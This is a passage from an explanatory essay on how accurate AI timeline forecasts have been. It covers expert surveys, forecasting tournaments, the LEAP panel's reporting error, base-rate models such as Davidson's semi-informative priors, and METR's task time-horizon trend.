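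Most of the people invited still didn't answer. The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in the fourth survey, for which AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of surveys with such low response rates, arguing that many AI researchers aren't worried about the risks, so they may have ignored the survey and would have answered differently. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that most people couldn't have known from the invitation that risk would come up, and that about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. She thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but are too few to affect the results much.

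The numbers support her on the dates. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Even if all of them had given very early dates and AI Impacts had excluded their answers, the median would have moved only to roughly the original 54th percentile, which is a small change when the answers are spread over decades.

Besides the possible bias from enthusiasts, two other sources of bias probably make the dates too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and they expected HLMI sooner. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented in the fourth survey. According to Portfolio.hu, the survey team attributes this to the companies now publishing less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names.

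Those missing researchers may well have different views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI which automates its own research would lead to explosive growth. We can't work out from 25 interviews how many years a fuller sample would take off the median. The new median might not deserve more trust either, since company researchers' dates raise the same doubts as those of AGI researchers.

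### Compared with one person's guess

In 2010, the LessWrong commenter put a bad Singularity at least 50 years away, in 2060 or later. In the 2022 survey, the median researcher's date for HLMI was 2060. The guess would have seemed respectable then compared with that survey, but almost two decades too late by the end of 2024. The two forecasts were about somewhat different events, and a match between a guess and a survey shows only that other people had the same idea at the time.

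The survey does reduce noise, because the median of hundreds of answers doesn't depend on which researcher a reader happens to meet. One researcher might answer 7 years and a colleague 50, so a reader who hears only one of them could be badly misled about what researchers think.

But the 7.6% figure also means that more than nine in ten respondents had not thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. They gave their estimates in a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes. So a survey date is mostly an average of informal guesses, although the survey defines the milestone and attaches probabilities to dates. The respondents had no more feedback on earlier predicted dates for human-level AI than the forum commenter did. Grace, who has led all four surveys, lists the inconsistency and unreliability of experts' predictions among the surveys' main weaknesses.

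An average such as 2047 also has no argument behind it for a critic to dispute. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The blogger reasons that AI already seems clever enough and mainly lacks the ability to work on long tasks without getting confused, which is improving exponentially. He also says what could make him wrong, such as a shortage of computing power around 2028. A critic of this forecast can look up the trend in task length or question whether it will continue.

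His median is 16 years earlier than the expert panel's 2050, partly because his milestone is easier to reach. It requires AI to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, while the panel's requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every one of them and a majority of panelists to agree. We can compare the two forecasts only because both came with definitions of their milestones.

Researchers can disagree about whether AGI exists even when they are given the same definition. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which nobody trained it. About 22% said that AGI, one of the forum commenters' milestones,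 already existed. Another 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. The sample is small, and the article doesn't make clear how Cybernews chose it.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid such disagreements by asking what its panelists will say when the time comes. This makes a vague question possible to score, but it caused a problem in the panel's first survey, in 2025. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for instance, AI completes years' worth of research in days or weeks. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, but it reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

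A forecast of the share of panelists who will choose a scenario is not the probability that the scenario will happen. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that AI will advance so dramatically that 90% of panelists choose the rapid scenario, and a 70% chance that only 5% do. The average share they expect is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%, but the most likely share is 5%. They could reasonably enter either number, and in both cases they believe there is a 30% chance that most panelists will choose "rapid". Someone else could give the rapid scenario no chance because they are certain that progress will be moderate, yet enter 23% because they expect that share of panelists to misjudge the progress as rapid.

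A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed this but struggled to persuade the institute. The forum writer titotal then explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (LEAP is the panel's name). In a comment on that post, the critic recalls first raising a separate objection, that the report had left out the words "best matching". Those words matter because a panelist can pick the rapid scenario as the closest of three without expecting everything in it to happen. The institute quickly accepted that point.

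The institute took longer to correct how it reported the share of votes. One of the report's authors, speaking personally, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. The author explained that the institute was using the panel's later judgement in place of the truth, so that it could reward accurate forecasts on a question with no objective answer. The institute later changed the report and *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the post that had announced it. The corrected wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match.

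The critic also complained that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that panelists couldn't answer "none of these". The author replied that someone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the nearest description, and that the question wasn't meant to cover extreme possibilities. Other people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened.

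The panel's 2026 question about AGI avoids the mistake over shares, because panelists had to give the probability that more than half of them will agree. Their answers are still forecasts of other people's opinions. A panelist who is sure the technology will exist by 2040, but expects colleagues to argue about it for another decade, should answer 2050.

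## How surveyed experts and forecasters did on questions that have resolved

Only one survey date for human-level AI has passed, the date of about 2022 from Donald Michie's survey. Human-level AI didn't arrive by then, but that shows little about the forecasting skill of people who gave it even odds. The dates from later surveys are all 2040 or later. Researchers and superforecasters have also answered questions about the next few years, such as how well the best AI would do on a mathematics test, and many of those questions have now resolved.

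Some early results were respectable. From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus ran a tournament of 100 questions about AI. On those that had resolved by the time of *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), participants had an average Brier score of 0.146. That is somewhat better than chance, and about what someone would get by giving 62% to the correct answer every time.

Forecasters did much worse in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran in mid-2021. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was in the far upper tail of their predictions.

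Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much closer. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. Two good forecasts could be luck, but he had also seen how badly forecasters in the 2021 contest had underestimated progress.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest test so far that includes both long-range and short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of whom specialised in AI and others in dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Because the institute could not wait until 2060 to award prizes for accuracy, it scored long-range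 answers by how well people predicted what other skilled forecasters would say. Participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports when superforecasters and experts expected "advanced AI". The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. Only nine AI specialists answered, and their median was also 2046.

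Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument did little to change either side's mind about the threats they discussed. The answers were also inconsistent afterward. In a survey after the tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because every year before 2070 is also before 2100.

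By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to four AI outcomes that happened. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
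| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If we score the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the specialists' forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95, so both did poorly.

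These four errors probably count as fewer than four independent errors, because the same language models improved at reading, exams and mathematics at the same time. Anyone who underestimated the models in general would have got all four questions wrong. The Olympiad question also asked for a year, so a forecast of a medal in the 2030s could have been resolved by 2025 only if it was too late.

The tournament's climate results are another reason to be cautious about the AI specialists' better scores. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. Specialists in both fields expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less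 accurate about climate technology. They may simply have been more optimistic about their own subjects.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in the earlier contest, experts underestimated AI progress even more than the forecasters did. So neither group's record is a good reason yet to prefer its date.

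Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

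### A group that expected AI by 2030

The participants in the 2022 tournament mostly expected advanced AI to be decades away. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest surveyed a very different group, asking people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. It found most of its 421 participants through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040.

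During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that greatly raised the best scores on two of the five tests. The table shows the scores before and after the announcement where they differ. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 means that a model did as well as a human expert.

| Test | Score at first | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
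| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecasts mostly right. They were almost exact on two tests, 7 percentage points too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low by 13 points on OSWorld and 20 on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%.

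The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their predictions after o3. Most participants could therefore start from a score of 24% and had to predict a rise of 17 points rather than 39. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and another model might have scored higher.

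Many of the participants who explained their Cybench forecasts expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that wins hacking contests could also help attackers. Others thought the test looked hard, and they didn't extrapolate the existing trend. People who expected a high score on SWE-Bench Verified argued that companies were training their models to do well on it. Epoch AI agreed that they were, even though the forecast turned out too high.

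Their largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The combined figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the corrected starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

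They made the opposite error about public opinion, which changed less than they expected. The median participant expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was around 0.6%. The participants, who think about AI a great deal, may have assumed that other people would soon do the same.

Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast of a higher rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many participants doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

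A participant who wrote about the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence had somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated revenue. A common complaint about AI forecasts is the reverse, that people underestimate how fast test scores will rise and overestimate how useful the systems will be.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters was more cautious than the AI Digest group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts were far below those of AI company heads. Many of the panel's short-range forecasts have already proved too low.

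The median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post makes the jump look smaller, because the hard section then had only 15 problems. Four other models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three.

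That is still a large error for a forecast of the following year, and the true error may have been larger. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The institute's post doesn't mention that higher score, and the two figures may come from different sets of problems.

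In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The longest such length for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

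On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that this was already close to the experts' figure, with more than seven months left. The figure rose so much in 18 days because METR had tested one new model, not because AI had become twice as capable in that time. Results like this tend to arrive in jumps.

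Both questions are about a record, which can only rise. A forecast for the end of 2026 can therefore prove too low at any time during the year, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Anyone who checks early will find that the only forecasts already proven wrong are those that were too low, so a list of "forecasts already beaten" exaggerates how often people underestimate AI. The programming forecast was still wrong, however the year ends.

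Todd, who is on the panel, scored five of his own forecasts in October 2026. Three fell within the ranges he had given and two were much too low. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest group had made a far better forecast months earlier.

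He thinks he went wrong by choosing numbers halfway between the slow progress of earlier years and the faster progress that began in 2024. AI kept to the faster trend. The hedge was reasonable in early 2025, because nobody knew whether that trend would last, and it would have produced good forecasts if progress had slowed.

### Milestones that came early, and some that came late

AI Impacts' surveys cover particular achievements as well as HLMI. In 2016, researchers' median forecast was that AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and chatbots could do that by 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports that survey, includes many such milestones that respondents expected within a decade, partly because their outcomes would show how reliable the experts were.

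The most striking case is in mathematics. According to Todd, the median date in the December 2024 survey for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. Examples include the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. The expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, which could take years. If it holds up, it came about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

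People notice milestones that arrive earlier than forecast before they can notice those that arrive later. Suppose researchers give ten achievements a median date of 2030, and their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so that five arrive before 2030 and five after. Anyone who lists the ones achieved by 2026 will find that they all came early. A fairer test uses milestones whose predicted dates have passed, whether or not AI has achieved them.

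In the 2016 survey, the median researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker in about six years, or around 2022. AI Impacts still listed this as a future task in 2023. Robots remain much worse at housework than language models are at exams. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives robots a success rate of 12% on real household tasks, compared with 89.4% on a test in computer simulation.

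Forecasts about driverless vehicles are harder to score. The 2016 respondents gave 2027 as the date when AI would drive a truck as well as a human, so that forecast has not yet resolved. Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in 2025, but in only five American cities.

Forecasts of wider effects have erred in both directions. Most of the expert panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by now. The detailed scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*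 that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update put it closer to 75%.

People who forecast AI have recently tended to underestimate its test scores and revenue. Their forecasts for the economy as a whole have been more accurate, and they have too often expected robots to succeed quickly. Moving every AI date earlier by the same amount would ignore these differences.

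### From next year's scores to the date of HLMI

The AI Digest group predicted test scores quite well, and its median date for HLMI was 2030. The AI Futures Project, whose staff helped create the follow-up survey for 2026, wrote that this would "naively" suggest HLMI is on track for about 2030. The inference has some appeal because the same people made both forecasts, and their test score predictions showed that they understood something about AI progress.

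But participants who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later had similar scores overall. Epoch AI found that the later group scored slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. These scores are therefore almost no help in choosing between the two groups' dates.

Suppose Ann and Ben both predict a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Ann expects HLMI in 2030 because she thinks a system that good at mathematics will soon be good at everything. Ben expects it in 2055 because he thinks real jobs need abilities that no test measures. The actual score is 40.7%. Both predictions were within a percentage point, so the result gives no reason to favor one HLMI forecast over the other.

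Epoch AI names two forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median date of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards HLMI, and more accurate forecasts of the scores can't settle that.

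Even RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure whether AI can do AI research, leaves out much of the work. Its problems give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, while real researchers deal with millions of lines of existing code. A model could therefore do very well on RE-Bench and still be unable to replace a research team. RE-Bench is even further from measuring HLMI if HLMI includes physical work. Epoch AI and AI Impacts give the survey's definition of HLMI in the same words, which seem to include robotics, while the AI Futures Project describes it as AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Participants who read the definition differently could have been forecasting events many years apart.

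The 2022 tournament allowed a more direct check on whether people who forecast the near future well should be trusted more about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't share a distinctive view of the long-term dangers, so a reader couldn't have settled on a view by following the best short-range forecasters. This is the best test available, but 38 questions are a small sample, and participants were estimating risks rather than dates for AI.

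Forecasting tournaments have shown that people who do well on some short-term questions tend to do well on later ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it an open problem whether this skill extends to questions decades ahead. None of the resolved questions was about solving alignment, so a good record on them provides even less support for predictions of when that will happen.

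Wrong short-range forecasts can be more useful than correct ones if the forecaster gave reasons. Someone who predicted advanced AI in 2060 because they expected Olympiad mathematics to take another decade has lost that reason and should now give an earlier date, while someone who chose 2060 because robots learn slowly still has theirs. The tournament's superforecasters are probably partly in the first position, because two of their four requirements for advanced AI, answering questions and solving programming problems, resemble the tests on which models improved faster than expected. Their 2060 date now looks too late for that milestone, but their errors are weaker evidence about HLMI, which requires much more.

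More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and the AI specialists gave 9%. Those forecasts will be eight years old, long enough to start testing whether the people who were right about 2025 were also right about a more distant date.

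## Dates drawn from trends, base rates and models

In 1989 the chess master David Levy asked 43 computer scientists and strong chess players at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton when a program would beat the human world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, beating Garry Kasparov. One of the 43 had named that year, according to MIRI. Thirteen had guessed 1992 to 1995, 28 had guessed years from 1998 to 2056, and one had said never.

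Levy had also calculated a date in 1986, by plotting the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extending the line until it reached world champion level, in 1994. He apparently didn't believe the result, since his own guess in 1989 was 2014, according to *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an exchange on an early internet forum. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, three years after the date from his graph and 17 years before his guess. Kurzweil also extended the trend and came within about a year.

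In his MIRI article, Muehlhauser took this story as a point in favour of simple extrapolation. Kurzweil's forecast supports that view, but Levy's graph was no more accurate than the people he asked. Whitley estimates that their median answer was about 2000, so both were off by three years.

Robert Hyatt, one of the 43, worked on a leading chess program and made his forecast worse by thinking harder about it. He had originally given 2000 as the date a program would beat the world champion. By March 1993 he had spent a couple of years on a single problem, how a program should judge an isolated pawn with no enemy pawns in its way. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program couldn't. He now expected a program to beat the champion between 2010 and 2020. Deep Blue did it in 1997, helped by the enormous number of positions it could examine.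 Someone close to the work sees the current obstacle very clearly, whereas a trend line reflects twenty years of progress past earlier ones.

Chess suited extrapolation unusually well. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, shows the best programs' ratings rising steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. The human champion was rated on the same scale, so forecasters knew what rating a program had to reach to match him. Muehlhauser argued in 2013 that a trend forecast of AI would need a measure that improves predictably and a level of that measure that reliably means AI has arrived. He knew of no measure that met both conditions.

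Even the chess question was ambiguous, because Levy hadn't said whether he meant a game or a match. One contributor to the 1993 exchange guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996 and a match in 1997, so the first guess was exactly right and the second was 23 years too late.

Muehlhauser cites a 2012 review of old technology forecasts, the most thorough he had seen, which suggests that extending a measured trend usually works better than asking experts. With AI, it has been hard to find the right trend to extend.

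### Counting the years without success

A forecaster who has no trend can still start from a base rate. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research got its name. Each year this person learns how much work and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what chance the person should give to AGI arriving by some later year.

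The traditional tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). By this rule, the founders of the field should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Those numbers are implausibly high for an ambitious research project. They also depend on the length of a trial, and using months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

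Davidson instead lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, 1/*N*. In his preferred version, the chance for the next year after *n* failed years is 1/(*N* + *n*), so it falls slowly as the failures add up.

The chance over several years follows from this. The probability of failing next year is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), the probability of then failing the year after is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. When we multiply *m* of these fractions together, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of success within *m* years:

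*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 failed years. For the ten years to 2036, *N* = 300 gives a probability of 10/379, or about 2.6%, and *N* = 100 gives 10/179, or about 5.6%. The table also shows more extreme choices.

| First-year chance in 1956 | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
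| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 1/3070 | 0.3% |

The middle column helps answer the argument that seventy years of failure shows AGI is far off. Someone who put the annual chance of AGI at 1/300 in 1956 would have lowered it only to 1/370 by now, so anyone who is very doubtful today must have started out that way.

The answer depends mostly on *N*. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with ambitious technologies that a scientific field was deliberately trying to build, with inventions that had transformed work and society, and with famous mathematical conjectures, looking at how long they had stayed open. In a made-up example, if researchers solved a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, then 20/(*N* + 19) should equal 0.25, so *N* is 61. His real comparisons gave a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for 1/*N*, with 1/300 as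 his central estimate. He called all of the arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

Davidson also questioned whether each calendar year should count as one trial. Far fewer people worked on AI in 1960 than do now, so he tried counting a trial each time the total amount of research, or the computing power used for the largest AI system, grew by 1%. Both were growing quickly, so these methods count many more trials in the years ahead. In 2021 the calendar version gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, the research version 8% and the computing version 15%. Davidson combined them using weights he set by intuition, including some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

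The obvious objection is that the person in isolation knows nothing about what AI can do. The 2.6% would be the same if the best program of 2026 could barely play draughts. Davidson lists this among the method's weaknesses and grants that, for some people, evidence about how close we are to AGI is the most important evidence. He thought at the time that omitting it made the near-term chances too high, since AI was nowhere near AGI. After five more years of progress, many people would say the omission makes those chances too low.

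The figure is still a useful starting point. By Bayes' rule, someone who moves from 2.6% to an even chance of AGI by 2036 needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The factor is about 17 if they start from 5.6%, and under 6 if they start from Davidson's 15%. The strength of the evidence seems a better thing to argue about than the date itself. A chatbot that passes exams might be only slightly more likely if AGI is near, whereas an AI that does most of the work of building its successor would be much more likely.

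### The length of task an AI can finish

AI's nearest equivalent to a chess rating is METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take humans. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a model tries each one six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for humans. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The expert panel tried to forecast the 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%. Time horizons measure how hard a task a model can do, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

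The time horizons of the best models have grown exponentially. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. Anyone extrapolating the trend has to choose one of these doubling times, and the data don't show which one to use.

For example, going from 16 hours, roughly the upper limit of METR's scale in May 2026, to a working month of 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. The last column of the table starts instead from 3.1 hours, METR's figure for the early Mythos model at 80% success.

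| Doubling time | To a month, at 50% success | To a month, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 23 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 37 months |

Counted from May 2026, the 50% dates in this table run from March 2027 to March 2028, and the strictest combination gives mid-2029. All the dates assume the same trend and the same test, and differ only in how much history they include and how often a month-long task has to succeed.

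The starting point is also uncertain. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and it had too few of the second kind. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or longer, METR had measured how long people take for only five and estimated the rest. It therefore warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

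The uncertainty was already large before then. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a month. So the month-long horizon that the example treats as a year away might have been nearly half reached or still several doublings away.

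The measured growth rate also depends on the tasks used. When METR replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the AIs' abilities had not changed. GPT-4 looked weaker on the new tasks and GPT-5 looked stronger, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, and the change is within its stated margin of error.

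In November 2026 METR published results on much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months. At the three doubling times, the task length would have grown from 16 hours in May to a 40-hour week between September and January. The trend has therefore held for another half year, as far as anyone can tell across a change of tasks. Reaching a working month would take two more doublings, or a little over seven months at the latest rate.

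A METR employee was right to forecast 2026 by extending a trend, but did less well because they chose the older, slower one. At the start of the year the best measured horizon was about five hours. On that trend it would double a little less than twice a year, reaching somewhat under 20 hours by December. Within a month the employee wrote, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that the forecasts already felt much too conservative.

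### What a month-long horizon would mean

Nobody knows what time horizon amounts to human-level AI, whereas chess forecasters knew what rating would beat the champion. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do everyone's job. It measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to the project, which overstates how long an experienced employee would take. The tasks also come with full instructions and answers a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, unclear aims and results that can't be scored automatically.

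Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. For tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and clicking, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. If these other horizons double as fast as the one for software, a hundredfold gap is a lag of only 6.6 doublings, or 27 months at four months each. METR found similar growth rates in several other fields, but the calculation assumes that whatever improves AI at coding will keep improving it at other work, such as making coffee, at the same rate.

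In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin thinks the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges, and that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group of people. The second objection matters less for dates than it first appears. If the human times were all twice too long, every horizon would halve, which would delay each milestone by one doubling time without changing the growth rate. An error that affected only the long tasks, for which METR had to estimate most of the times, would matter more because it would bend the trend line.

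The stronger objection is that the chart measures only the kind of work at which AI is improving fastest. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

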